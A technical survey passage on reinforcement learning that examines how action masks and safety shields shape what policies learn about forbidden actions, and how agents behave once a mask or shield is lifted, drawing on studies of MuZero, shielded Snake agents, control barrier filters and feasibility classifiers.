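Inside the search, where there is no mask, the policy's learned avoidance of illegal moves is good but incomplete. *Assessing Policy, Loss and Planning Combinations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes MuZero's policy as setting the exploration of illegal moves to 0, and proposes an agent that predicts legal moves directly so that it also works with other kinds of search. But in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues found illegal moves in the search. They trained MuZero on Gomoku, where five stones in a row wins, and added a decoder that turns the model's internal states back into pictures of the board. In one search tree, MuZero placed a stone on an occupied point and continued making moves after the game had ended. The pictures of these impossible positions were blurry.

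The errors did little harm. When Guei and colleagues used the model to continue 500 games past their end, its estimates of the winner stayed accurate for about ten imagined steps. Positions past the end of the game made up a larger share of the search near the end of a game, when few legal moves were left, and when the search ran more simulations. In Go and Gomoku, more simulations still made the agents play better.

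A move that works but was always masked would be a harder test, because the model would have to predict consequences it has never seen. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested something close to this in *What model does MuZero learn?*, using two control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards the model predicted for a policy with the rewards the policy would actually earn. The predictions became less accurate as the policy moved further from the one that had collected the training data. The network's move probabilities reduced the effect of these errors by steering the search towards moves for which the model was more accurate. The same steering would keep the search away from a newly unmasked move, whether the move was good or bad.

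## What happens when a safety shield is removed?

A safety shield blocks actions that are valid but harmful, so removing it tests what the policy has learned about danger. In two studies, frozen policies trained with a shield did worse after it was removed than policies that never had one. Penalizing the agent for each blocked action during training reversed that result in one study and only narrowed the gap in the other. In a third study, agents that kept learning while the shield was gradually phased out ended up with almost no violations.

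### Blocking before the choice or after it

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of shield. A pre-shield is a mask that removes every action whose risk exceeds a threshold, and the agent chooses from the rest. A post-shield lets the agent choose from the full list and replaces the choice if it is too risky. The designer decides on the replacement, which could be a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action, or the safe action with the highest estimated value.

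One definition of an action's risk is the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible. This definition is harmless while the shield is on, because the shield also blocks later dangerous actions. An agent can therefore walk safely along the edge of a cliff. Without the shield, the same walk is safe only if the policy itself never steps off.

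A pre-shield has the same effect on learning as any other mask. In the earlier example with allowed logits of +3 and −3, a single blocked action gets a probability of 4.7% once the mask is lifted. If that action is a step off the cliff and the agent passes through ten such states, it has a 38% chance of falling.

### What an override teaches

When a shield overrides the agent, the environment carries out a different action from the one the agent proposed, and the learning algorithm has to credit the outcome to one of the two. This choice hardly matters while the shield is on, but it can determine what the policy does after the shield is removed.

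Suppose a robot at a corner can turn, brake or drive straight over a ledge. Turning earns 1 point, braking earns 0, and the task then ends. All three logits start at 0. The table below shows values calculated for this invented case. The first three columns of numbers give the average first update to each logit. The last column gives the probability that the robot drives over the ledge without the shield, once training has made the "turn" logit 6 higher than the "brake" logit.

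| Training | Turn | Brake | Straight on | Straight on, shield removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 4.7% |
| Override to "turn", proposal credited | 0.11 | −0.22 | 0.11 | 50% |
| Override to "brake", proposal credited | 0.22 | −0.11 | −0.11 | 0.25% |
| Either override, executed action credited | 0.22 | −0.22 | 0 | 4.7% |
| Proposal charged 1 point, no other reward | 0.33 | 0 | −0.33 | under 0.25% |

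In the second row, choosing to drive straight on always leads to a turn, so it earns 1 point. The agent can't tell the two actions apart, and training reinforces both equally. A better replacement makes the dangerous proposal more attractive. A poor replacement, such as braking, teaches the agent to avoid the proposals that trigger it, but the agent still learns only the value of braking and nothing about the ledge.

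Crediting the executed action leaves the dangerous action's logit at its initial value on average, as naive masking does. Similarly, a Q-learning agent that stores the proposed action learns to value driving straight on as much as turning, while one that stores the executed action never directly updates its estimate for driving straight on.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) explains that an algorithm that learns from its current policy's own behavior, such as PPO, must store the proposed action, while one that learns from a buffer of old data can store either the proposed action or the filtered one. The paper also warns that the agent may come to depend on the filter and perform badly without it.

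### A navigation test of overrides

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, tested this with an agent that moves through a two-dimensional world of obstacles towards a goal. The agent chooses a velocity instead of picking from a list, so there are no logits to mask. A filter changes the velocity as little as possible to keep the agent from approaching an obstacle too fast. All agents earned points for getting closer to the goal and lost 1 point for a collision. Some also received a penalty whenever their proposed velocity broke the filter's safety condition.

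Yang and colleagues trained four versions with PPO and measured how often each reached the goal in 1,000 random worlds.

| Training | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor proposal penalty | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Proposal penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and proposal penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The agent trained with only the filter looked almost perfect with the filter on, but did worse than an agent trained without one once the filter was removed. This is expected from the second row of the robot example. A filtered agent can aim straight at the goal, let the filter steer it around the obstacle, and collect the progress reward. It never collides in training, so it never receives the collision penalty.

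Nearly all of the gain in unfiltered success came from the penalty on proposals. Adding the filter to the penalty during training raised unfiltered success by only 0.8 points, which is within the sampling error for 1,000 worlds. The filter made a larger difference when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the agent's motion. The combination then succeeded 91.7% of the time, compared with 87.6% for the penalty alone. A humanoid robot they trained with the combined method also avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter.

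Other recent work mostly keeps the filter on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained under a filter, without knowing about it, can reach the best performance that the safety constraint allows. The filter must prevent every violation, interfere as little as possible, and stay on unchanged after training. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent's own proposals are safe. In the robot example, where the filter overrides to "turn", an agent that always proposes "turn" and one that always proposes "straight on" are both optimal, but only the first stays safe when the filter is removed.

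*FAITH* (2026) follows the same approach: its task reward has no safety term, and the filter stays with the policy. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots for competitive games, says it is critical to use the same filter in training and deployment. Its policies learn to avoid unnecessary overrides, since an override can make them lose the game. They therefore have some incentive to propose safe actions, but only where an override would hurt their results.

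### Training with a shield and playing without one

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) studies a two-player version of Snake. A snake wins by eating all the apples of its color first or by cutting off the other snake. At each crossing, the shield estimates the probability that each corridor leads to a collision within a limited number of steps. It blocks the corridors that are too risky but always leaves at least one open.

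They trained deep Q-learning agents in four ways: without a shield, with a shield that blocked corridors carrying more than a 1% risk, and with two "informed" shields. An informed shield also gives the agent a reward of −100 for each blocked action, the same as for losing the game. One informed shield used the 1% threshold, and the other blocked only actions with a risk above 50%.

Könighofer and colleagues ran this comparison for two reward schemes, each on its own map. The cautious agent earned 30 points per apple and 100 for winning by eating apples, and lost 100 for a loss or a tie. It earned nothing extra for cutting off its opponent. The reckless agent earned 10 per apple and 100 for any win, and lost 100 for a loss and 50 for a tie, so this scheme rewarded attacking the other snake.

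During training, every shielded agent collected more reward than the unshielded one. Könighofer and colleagues paused training every 10,000 steps and played 1,000 games with the shield off. In these games, the agents trained without a shield earned more and collided less often than the shielded agents under both reward schemes. Only the informed shield with the strict threshold clearly reduced the cautious agent's collisions compared with the other shields, and it still didn't match unshielded training. The paper plots the collisions as curves but doesn't tabulate the counts.

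After training, the researchers ran the reckless agents for 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 games with the strict one. The paper gives the training length as 270,000 steps in one place and 270,000 episodes in another.

| Training | Average reward, shield off | Wins, shield off | Average reward, shield on | Wins, shield on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 78.13 | 870 | 95.97 | 913 |
| Shield, 1% threshold | 39.06 | 698 | 93.26 | 906 |
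| Shield, 1% threshold, −100 per blocked action | 60.28 | 776 | 97.50 | 919 |
| Shield, 50% threshold, −100 per blocked action | 45.05 | 741 | 96.89 | 925 |

With the shield on, the four agents won between 906 and 925 games, a gap that could easily be chance. Without it, the agent trained under a plain shield won 208 fewer games, while the agent trained without a shield won only 43 fewer. The penalty for blocked actions recovered 78 of the 172 wins separating those two agents with the strict threshold, and 43 with the permissive one. These differences are too large to be chance variation across the 1,000 games, but the table covers one trained policy per method, and a second training run might have come out differently.

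Könighofer and colleagues attribute the plain shield's result to the agent never receiving a negative reward for an unsafe action, so that action can look like a safe alternative. For the informed shields, they suggest that the penalty comes too early. The agent loses 100 points for an action that could lead to a collision several steps later, rather than for the action that immediately causes one, which may make it harder to learn what the danger is.

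The size of the penalty may add to the confusion. Under the strict shield, an action with a 2% risk gets the same penalty as a certain crash, so the agent can't learn from the penalty which blocked action is worse.

The agents' style of play may be another cause. All three of the reckless agents trained with a shield concentrated on getting close to the other snake to cut it off. The shield made this strategy safe during training by intervening before any collision, whereas an agent trained without a shield faced the consequences of each failed attack. Without the shield, the agents trained with it were therefore in dangerous positions more often and had less practice at escaping them. Könighofer and colleagues did not separate these two effects. One way to do so would be to start all the agents from the same dangerous positions and compare how often they escape.

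Training without a shield did not produce a safe agent either, since adding the shield still gave that agent 43 more wins. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) reports a similar lack of safety in agents trained without a shield, with a penalty of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for each safety violation. Larger penalties made the agents safer but did not rule out violations.

### Switching the shield off during training

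Könighofer and colleagues tested frozen policies. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, instead removed the shield partway through training and let the agent keep learning. They used six small grid worlds in which the agent sees only part of its situation. In Obstacle, it crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it is. In Refuel, a rover must reach the far corner before its battery runs out. In Avoid and Evade, the agent must get past moving robots, and in Intercept it must catch one before it escapes. In Rocks, it collects valuable rocks and leaves dangerous ones alone.

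The shield works as a mask. It tracks every state the agent could be in and allows only actions that keep the agent safe in all of them. In the runs where the shield was switched off, the policy also received this set of possible states as input. The learning algorithm was REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that updates after whole episodes.

Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes, with the shield fully on for the first 1,000. The shield was then removed in the sudden version, while in the gradual version it was applied with a probability p that fell from 1 to 0, so unsafe actions got through more and more often and the agent received the negative reward for them. The table shows the number of episodes with a safety violation, averaged over the six worlds.

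| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual fade-out | 27 | 5 |

All 1,867 violations in the sudden version must have happened in the 4,000 episodes after the switch, so 47% of those episodes had a violation. The 1,000 episodes under the mask had evidently not taught the policy to stay safe without it. Carr and colleagues write that such an agent relies too heavily on the shield, and that it remembers some good decisions but still has to learn to avoid unsafe actions.

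The fade-out cut violations during learning by a factor of about 70 compared with the sudden switch. The shield staying on longer could explain part of this reduction, but not all of it unless the fade was extremely slow. The paper's lists of training settings don't include the speed of the fade. If p fell evenly over the remaining 4,000 episodes, a policy that kept making one unsafe choice per episode would have violated the rule about 2,000 times. There were only 27 violations, so the policy must have learned from a few bad experiences while most of its episodes still ended well.

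The worlds also differ widely, which the averages don't show. In Obstacle, a random agent without a shield crashes after about 12 steps, so the shield has a lot to block. In Evade, the shield often blocks nothing, so removing it should matter much less.

Even when the shield was switched off suddenly, agents trained with it committed half as many violations after learning as agents trained without one, the opposite of the result in Snake. Differences in training explain this better than differences between the games. Carr and colleagues' agents had 4,000 episodes after the switch to correct their mistakes, and the shield had already led them to rewards that unshielded agents rarely found. The Snake agents were tested without further training. Shielded training can therefore be a good start if the agent keeps learning after the shield is removed, but a bad one otherwise.

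*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) phases the shield in during training instead of removing it. In one of its grid worlds, the shield was off for the first 10 episodes, on every other episode after episode 20, and always on after episode 30. Because the shield is on at the end, the experiment doesn't show how the trained agent would behave without it.

### A guarantee for the policy without its shield

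Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, prove that a policy trained under an override can be safe after the override is gone. Their method needs a backup policy μ that can already avoid harm from the starting state, though it need not be good at the task. It also needs an estimate Q̄(s,a) of the probability of harm if the agent takes action a and the backup then takes over. The shield steps in when

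Q̄(s,a) − Q̄(s,μ) > η

that is, when the proposal is more dangerous than the backup's own action by more than a threshold η.

When that happens, the backup takes control in the real environment, but the learner's training record ends with a reward of −1 for the proposed action. The learner gets no credit for what follows, so a good replacement can't make a dangerous proposal look good, as in the last row of the robot example.

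The proof compares two kinds of episode. If the policy never triggers the shield, the episode is identical with and without it. Removing the shield can therefore add harm only in episodes where the policy would have triggered it. A policy that does nearly as well as possible in the modified task rarely triggers it, because each trigger costs a point and ends the stream of rewards. Theorem 1 in the paper turns this into a limit on the final policy's probability of harm without the shield:

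Q̄(d₀,μ) + min(σ + η, 2γ) / (1 − γ) + ε

The first term is the estimated risk of the backup policy from the start. The number σ measures how far the estimate Q̄ may understate danger, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the learner's shortfall from the best possible total reward in the modified task. The probability of harm is an average over episode lengths, with longer episodes weighted less.

The guarantee requires harm to be permanent and followed by no reward, and all other rewards to lie between 0 and 1. The estimate must not understate danger by more than σ, and the learner must come within ε of the optimum. Every state with a blocked action must also have an unblocked one. This last condition always holds if η isn't negative and the backup uses only the agent's own actions. When it fails, an optimal policy may deliberately take a blocked action, because the rewards it collects on the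 way outweigh the penalty.

These conditions are strict. With a discount factor of 0.99, a threshold of 0.01 already makes the second term equal to 1, so the limit is uninformative. With a threshold of 0.0005 and a perfect estimate, that term is 0.05. For ε to add no more than another 0.05, the learner must come within 0.05 points of the optimum, when the most it could earn is 100 points.

A larger charge relaxes the requirement on the learner, because Wagener and colleagues show that ε is divided by the size of the charge. With a charge of 100, a shortfall of 5 points adds only 0.05. But a larger charge also weakens the guarantee about reward. The possible loss rises from 101 points to 200 for each unit of probability that the best policy would trigger the shield.

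This guarantee does not cover the Snake agents, even those penalized for blocked actions. Their shield looked only a limited number of steps ahead, so it could miss later danger, and there is no evidence that the agents came close to an optimal policy. Wagener and colleagues report that their agents, trained with PPO on simulated robots, could run safely without the intervention.

An operator usually can't measure ε but can count how often the policy triggers an override, and the argument behind the theorem also works with that count. The probability of harm in an episode without the override is at most the probability with it plus the probability that the policy triggers it at least once. If a frozen policy triggers its override in 8 of 1,000 test episodes, removing the override should add harm in at most roughly 0.8% of episodes, as long as the situations stay the same. For a mask, the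 same test requires sampling from the full softmax and recording how often the sample is a blocked action.

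## How can a policy be trained so that its mask can be lifted?

In ordinary masked training, the logit of a forbidden action is determined by the network's initial weights and by whatever carries over from training in other states. Researchers have tried to fix this by training a classifier that can replace the mask, by adding loss terms that push forbidden logits down, and by letting the policy keep learning after the mask changes. These methods differ most when a forbidden action later becomes usable.

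### Feasibility classification

In the classifier that Zabounidis and colleagues add to the policy network, each action gets its own linear layer h_a, which reads the shared features and estimates the probability that the action is valid:

ν̂(s,a) = σ(h_a(φ(s)))

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The training labels come from the same code that produces the mask, so the classifier gets the right answer for every action in every training state, including actions the agent has never taken. Its loss joins the PPO loss with a coefficient λ, which is 10 in the main experiments:

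L_total = L_PPO + λ · L_cls

The gradient of the new term flows through the classifier into the shared features, but it does not reach a forbidden action's own weights, so that action's logit changes only because the features change. The features become more useful because the new term trains the network to distinguish a ladder from a corridor. In the main experiments, the correlation between features of valid and invalid states fell from about 0.8 to 0.4. The drop was much smaller for "descend" during early training.

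Always answering "invalid" is right for 81 to 88% of Craftax's mask entries, so training the classifier for accuracy alone would teach it little. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore start from the focal loss, which multiplies each example's loss by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the classifier gave to the correct answer. An easy example with p = 0.99 keeps 0.0001 of its normal loss, and a hard one with p = 0.6 keeps 0.16.

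The focal loss treats a mistake about a hopeless action like a mistake about the agent's favorite one. The KL-balanced version weights actions by how much a mistake would change behavior. It computes the policy under the true mask and again under the predicted one. Both masks set blocked logits to about −20 instead of minus infinity, so that the logarithms stay finite. Each action's weight is then

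w_a = π(a|s) · |log π_true(a|s) − log π_pred(a|s)|

The program divides these weights by their sum in each state and uses them in the focal loss.

In an invented corridor state, the logits are 3 for "descend", 2 for "right", 0 for "left" and −2 for "craft", and only "right" and "left" are valid. The classifier wrongly marks "descend" as valid. The log-probability of "descend" is about −22.1 under the true mask and −0.35 under the predicted one, and its probability under the full softmax is 70%, so its weight is about 15.3. The weight of "right" is 0.32. After the division, "descend" gets 98% of the state's weight, so the classifier learns mainly from this mistake. This calculation takes π(a|s) to be the full softmax, as the paper's notation suggests. If π(a|s) were the masked policy, "descend" would have a weight of almost zero, and the loss would barely correct the mistake.

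Because the method divides by the sum, it ranks mistakes within a state but doesn't rank states by how much damage their mistakes would do. If the classifier's only mistake is to let "craft" through, the raw weight is about 180 times smaller, but "craft" still ends up with 84% of the state's weight. When the classifier makes no mistake, every weight is zero, and the code needs a special rule to avoid dividing by zero.

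### What the predicted mask costs

The table compares the Craftax scores of agents trained with a mask and a classifier, with a mask alone, and without a mask.

| Network | No mask in training | Mask only, true mask | Mask and KL-balanced classifier, true mask | Mask and KL-balanced classifier, predicted mask | Mask and focal classifier, predicted mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-MLP | 26.9 | 30.4 | 28.7 | 28.6 | 13.7 |
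| PPO-RNN | 36.7 | 38.3 | 38.1 | 36.4 | 27.5 |
| PPO-Hybrid | 43.9 | 45.6 | 48.8 | 43.2 | 21.2 |

Zabounidis and colleagues report a 2% loss from running without true masks, but they compare the 43.2 that agents scored with predicted masks to the 43.9 scored by agents trained without any mask. The agents that scored 43.2 scored 48.8 with true masks, so replacing true masks with predicted ones lowered their score by about 11%. The same comparison gives a loss of about 4% for PPO-RNN and under 1% for PPO-MLP, whose scores varied by about 3 points between seeds. On Craftax-Classic the loss was at most about 3%, and in Corridor-5 there was none.

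Comparing with unmasked training is useful in practice because an operator who expects to run the policy without a mask could train without one from the start. With the classifier, the agents perform about as well as those trained without a mask, with PPO-MLP slightly better and the other two slightly worse. The classifier's advantage is faster learning. In Corridor-5, PPO-Hybrid reached a score of 1.0 after 65% of training with a mask and classifier, and after 84% without a mask.

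An appendix experiment supports the same conclusion. A classifier added to unmasked training was just as accurate, at 99%, and the agents caught up with the masked ones by 400 million steps. Under predicted masks, the performance of agents trained with a true mask dropped to that of agents trained without one.

Another appendix varies the coefficient λ from 0.1 to 20 and reports that values of 5 or more keep predicted-mask scores within 5% of true-mask scores. That doesn't fit the 11% loss in the main results, which used a coefficient of 10. The agents in the second experiment finished at about 43 to 46 points, so their scores may have had less room to fall than those of the agents that reached 48.8.

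The abstract of Zabounidis and colleagues' conference version instead emphasizes that the classifier improves on masking alone even when true masks remain available. The table supports this for PPO-Hybrid, which gained 7% with the classifier. PPO-RNN scored about the same, and PPO-MLP's average was lower.

With 43 actions, a predicted mask that is 99% accurate per action makes an average of 0.43 mistakes per state. If mistakes were independent, about 35% of states would contain at least one. Some mistakes block an action that the agent needs, while others let through a forbidden action whose logit the policy gradient never corrected in such states. In the earlier corridor example with a similarity of 0.8, letting "descend" through once gives it an 86% chance of being chosen.

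A classifier that predicts which actions are valid restores a mask, but it does not make the full softmax safe. Zabounidis and colleagues tested their agents with true and predicted masks, but not on the full softmax. They also note that predicted masks create conditions that differ from training, and suggest training a separate policy head by imitation under predicted masks.

For an always-masked action, the classifier is trained only on the label "invalid", so it can reach perfect accuracy on that action by always rejecting it. If the rule changes, the classifier will keep blocking the action. An operator can inspect and override the classifier's output, which is an advantage over a policy that gives the action a low score, but after an override the action's probability depends on a logit that was never trained.

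### Pushing forbidden logits down

Lassoued and colleagues intend their gradient-based penalty on the total probability of invalid actions for the permanent rules of the factory. They expect the policy to learn these rules and gradually need the mask less. Their experiments don't test this, because the reported agents ran with the mask on. Those agents beat the average of 12 simple scheduling rules by about 3% on small problems and 1.1% on large ones. The only ablation compares training with and without masking on a problem with 15 jobs and 15 machines. Without masking, the environment replaced each invalid choice with a random valid one, and training was less stable and ended with a lower reward. They don't test the effect of the penalty separately, and the paper's training algorithm, as listed, includes the mask but not the penalty.

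The penalty is also weak when nearly all actions are invalid. It pushes down the logit of an invalid action k in proportion to π_k(1 − u), where π_k is the action's probability and u is the total probability of all invalid actions. This push is tiny when u is close to 1. In an untrained µRTS policy with 2 valid squares and 574 invalid ones, the pushes on all the invalid logits add up to only 0.0035 times the penalty coefficient.

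*Graph Transformers and Stabilized Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Dynamic Routing* (2026), which trains agents to route traffic through optical networks, uses a logarithmic penalty on the "valid mass", the total probability that the full softmax gives to valid actions. The simplest such penalty is −log μ, where μ is the valid mass, and it pushes each forbidden logit down with strength π_k. In the µRTS example these pushes add up to 0.997, which is 288 times as strong. Both penalties weaken as the forbidden actions become unlikely, so with plain gradient steps the probability of those actions would again fall roughly as 1/T.

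The optical-network method needs this penalty because it collects data with the masked policy but optimizes the full softmax. It corrects for the difference with importance sampling, which weights each sample by the ratio of the full softmax probability to the masked one. For every allowed action, that ratio equals the valid mass. If nothing in the objective favors valid actions, the ratio can shrink towards zero and make training unstable. The method also gives less weight to samples from states where the policy does no better than chance at telling valid from invalid actions.

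*Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the comparison by Hou and co-workers mentioned earlier, introduced this kind of off-policy training for masks. It also proposed a composite objective that improves the masked policy while lowering the probabilities of invalid actions. In µRTS, the off-policy method did better than the others even after the mask was removed, and the composite method scaled well to complex tasks. The paper recommends the off-policy method for most tasks, but the instability in the optical-network work suggests that it may need the extra penalty when few actions are valid.

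Hou and colleagues also prove that the naive masking gradient differs from the proper one by a term that changes the probabilities of invalid actions. They conclude that naive masking trains the masked and unmasked policies together. But when the advantages are exact, that term averages to zero, as in the earlier derivation.

### When a penalized action becomes useful

A direct penalty teaches the policy to avoid an action only because the mask blocked it. If the action later becomes useful, the policy has to unlearn the avoidance, and it has few chances to do so. If a penalty has lowered the action's probability to 0.0001, the agent tries it about once in 10,000 visits. With one forbidden action at an untrained logit of 0, as in the earlier worked example, the agent would try that action about once in 21 visits. The average plain gradient step is proportional to the action's probability,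 so the first upward steps after a penalty are also about 470 times smaller for the same advantage.

The penalty can do harm even if the rules never change, because it can bring back the valid-action suppression that masking had removed. Suppose the agent in the corridor and ladder example, with a similarity of 0.8, has not yet reached the ladder. In the corridor, the penalty lowers the logit of "descend" by 5 and raises the logit of each of the two moves by 2.5, since the changes sum to zero. On the ladder, the changes are −4 and +2, so the probability of "descend" there falls from 33% to about 0.1%.

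The classifier avoids most of this problem by putting the labels into a separate output. It can label "descend" as invalid in the corridor without directly lowering the policy's logit for it. This is a strong reason to prefer a classifier if the operator expects the set of valid actions to change. A direct penalty suits rules that will stay in place, if the agent sees enough states where each sometimes-masked action is allowed.

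### Training on after the mask changes

Continued training gives the policy evidence about a newly available action, but the policy has to make failed attempts to get it. The number of failures depends on how much of the mask is removed. Suppose that only one of 574 forbidden squares becomes usable. If the operator removes the whole mask, the policy in the worked example picks that square about once in 600 choices and wastes most of the others. If the operator unmasks only that square, the policy picks it about once in 21 choices. Gradually fading out the mask, which worked well in the shielding experiments, spreads out the failed attempts in a similar way.

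In *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) study how much reward an agent must lose to learn an unknown mask. In their Markov decision process (MDP), a formal model of states, actions and rewards, an episode lasts H steps with a reward of 0 to 1 per step, and an invalid action ends all further reward in that episode. Each attempted action reveals an exact score φ(s,a)·u, and the action is valid if the score is positive. The agent knows the d features in φ but not the d numbers in u.

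Their Theorem 2.1 gives a lower limit on the worst-case expected loss over T episodes, compared with always playing the best policy:

(H/4) · min(T, d − 1)

The proof uses a room with d − 1 doors, only one of which is valid. Choosing a wrong door loses the whole episode's score, and the score doesn't show which of the other doors is right. An algorithm that assumes the most favorable mask consistent with its observations loses at most H · min(T, d), because each exploratory mistake gives one new equation for the unknown numbers, so it makes at most d such mistakes. With 200 steps per episode (H), 128 features (d) and many episodes (T), the lower and upper limits on the loss are 6,350 and 25,600 points.

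If the rewards and the effects of actions are also unknown, Theorem 2.3 shows that learning the mask adds a separate cost to the cost of learning the rest. With probability at least 1 − δ, the added loss is at most

H · (min(T, d) + √((T/2) · log(2/δ)))

For 10,000 episodes, 128 features and 95% confidence, that equals the reward from about 264 full episodes. The theorem assumes that the ordinary learning algorithm's guarantee still holds when invalid actions cut episodes short. This does not follow automatically from the algorithm's guarantee without a mask.

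An agent can lose much less reward than in the worst case by choosing where to make its mistakes. Reboul and colleagues describe a variant in which some doors lead to a long, safe corridor, and actions with the same features as the original doors reappear at its end. Testing a door at the start can lose all H points, whereas an episode spent testing one at the end of the corridor loses at most 2. The optimistic algorithm never uses the corridor, because it rates every untried door as slightly better. Their alternative, λ-planning, looks for the route to an untested action with the lowest ratio of reward given up to probability of getting there. An operator could apply the same idea to a newly unmasked action by first allowing it near the end of an episode, if a mistake there loses little reward.

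Reboul and colleagues also study a mask that changes between tasks while everything else stays the same. An agent that never retried an action it had found invalid would never discover that the action had become valid. They therefore assume that the new u lies within a distance ρ of the old one, and have the agent retest every action whose validity could have changed. An action keeps its old status if its score was further from zero than ρ times the length of its feature vector. With ρ = 0.13 and a feature vector of length 1, the agent must retest only actions with scores between −0.13 and 0.13.

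The evidence for this transfer comes from simulations of 1,000 random problems with 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode. Starting from the old mask reduced the loss for both algorithms, especially when ρ was small. λ-planning outperformed the optimistic algorithm at every feature dimension except the smallest, and its lead grew over a sequence of five changing tasks. Knowing only part of the old mask also helped. The problems were tiny, though, and no theorem in the paper covers transfer.

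Neural policies rarely meet these conditions. A failed order in µRTS wastes a step without showing how close it came to being valid, and the network has to learn its own features. The framework also fits rules better than prohibitions, because the environment may not signal that an action was forbidden.

The table compares the remedies in the two situations an operator may face after lifting the mask.

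| Remedy | Information needed | If the action stays invalid | If the action becomes usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility classifier | Correct mask labels during training | The predicted mask blocks it, apart from classifier errors | The classifier keeps blocking it until someone overrides or retrains it |
| Direct penalty on invalid probability | Correct mask labels during training | The policy should rarely choose it, but Lassoued and colleagues report no test | The policy avoids it and must unlearn the avoidance |
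| Off-policy or composite training | Correct mask labels during training | Hou and colleagues report good results for the off-policy method in µRTS | The policy tries it rarely if training lowered its logit |
| Gradual fade-out | An environment where some failures are acceptable | The policy learns to avoid it from its own mistakes | The policy can learn to use it if the action already works during the fade |
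| Continued training after the change | Access to the changed environment and time to explore | The policy learns to avoid it after some failed attempts | The policy learns to use it, at a speed that depends on its starting logit |
| Planned mask learning | Known features, exact validity scores and a limit on how far the mask has moved | The agent stops trying it once the scores rule it out | The agent retests it if the limit on the change allows it to be valid |

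## What follows for actions forbidden in training and permitted later?

A policy can finish masked training with almost any score on a forbidden action, and its behavior under the mask doesn't reveal that score. An operator who plans to permit the action can read the score directly, but it doesn't help much in predicting what happens after the agent first uses the action. Language models are a more complicated case because their scores come from pretraining and they can read a description of a new option.

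### What behavior under the mask can't show

Suppose two copies of a policy differ only in the weights of one always-masked action k, whose logit z_k is −5 in every state for one copy and 50 for the other. The probability of an episode is the product, over its steps, of the masked policy's probability of the action taken and the environment's probability of the next state. Neither depends on z_k, so each episode has the same probability under both copies, as does every score or error count calculated from episodes. Running more episodes therefore cannot distinguish the copies.

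If no loss term uses the full softmax, z_k doesn't affect the gradient of any weight except k's own. Two copies of the policy that start with the same random seed therefore stay identical except in those weights, so an evaluator couldn't tell them apart by their learning curves.

Behavior gives partial evidence about an action that is masked in only some states. Suppose the features of the ladder and the corridor have the same length L and a similarity of 0.8. Leaving out the bias, the logit of "descend" in the corridor is

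z(corridor) = 0.8 · z(ladder) + 0.6 · L · (w·u)

where u is the direction, of length 1, in which the corridor's features depart from the ladder's. The agent's choices on the ladder carry information about the first term only. With L = 10 and w·u = 0.5, the second term adds 3 points to the logit, enough to make "descend" 20 times as likely in the corridor.

### Reading the logits instead

The network computes z_k at every step, even when the mask is on, so a logging program can compute the full softmax while the masked policy acts. Zabounidis and colleagues evidently did this when they tracked "descend" while it was masked. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) applies a similar idea to language-model agents, comparing them by the probabilities they give to possible actions without running them. One of its comparisons masks badly formed actions, and the later experiments don't use the mask.

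These logs can also predict how long the agent would go without using a forbidden action. Let u(s) be the total probability that the full softmax gives to forbidden actions in state s. For every allowed action, the full softmax equals the masked probability times 1 − u(s). Multiplying over an episode gives

P(no forbidden action in the episode) = E′[ Π_t (1 − u(s_t)) ]

where E′ is the average over episodes played with the mask on. The formula is exact for a frozen policy that samples its actions in an unchanged environment. If the forbidden share is 1% at each of 200 steps, the unmasked agent gets through the episode without a forbidden action 13% of the time. At 0.1% per step, it does so 82% of the time. Counting forbidden samples, the test described for shields, estimates the same quantity, but a share of 1 in 100,000 would show up only about once in 100,000 steps. The calculation shows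 it in a single state.

The log is reliable only until the policy takes a forbidden action that has an effect. In µRTS, an order to an empty square doesn't change the map, so the next state is much like those in the log. But a delivery robot whose mask has always blocked "open door" can reach new places once the mask is removed. If it picks that action with a probability of 0.1% per step, it has an 18% chance of opening a door within 200 steps, and the log gives that figure correctly. The log has no data from the stairwell behind the door, however. Because the robot has never trained there, its logits for allowed actions may be nearly equal, which is when removing a mask does the most damage.

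Permitting an action can also change the network's input. If the robot's input includes a list of permitted actions, the entry for doors has always been "no", so the operator should recompute the logits with that entry changed. For an agent that searches ahead, the network's probabilities are only the starting point of the search. The operator can run the search on logged positions with the new move allowed and count how often the search chooses it, without carrying it out.

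### Four ways to forbid an action

Designers can forbid an action during training by masking it, penalizing the agent for taking it, having the environment block it when the agent chooses it, or leaving it out of the interface. Each method leaves a frozen policy with a different probability of taking the action once it is permitted.

In an invented task that ends after one action, one allowed action earns 1 point, another earns 0, and the forbidden action would earn 2. Training includes an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.2, so the logits of two actions the agent has tried end up 5 apart for each point of difference in their rewards.

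| How the action was forbidden | Reward during training | Logit relative to the best allowed action | Probability once permitted | Average visits until the first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | none, never tried | −2.5 | 7.5% | 13 |
| Absent from the interface | none, never tried | −2.5 | 7.5% | 13 |
| Chosen but blocked | 0 | −5 | 0.67% | 150 |
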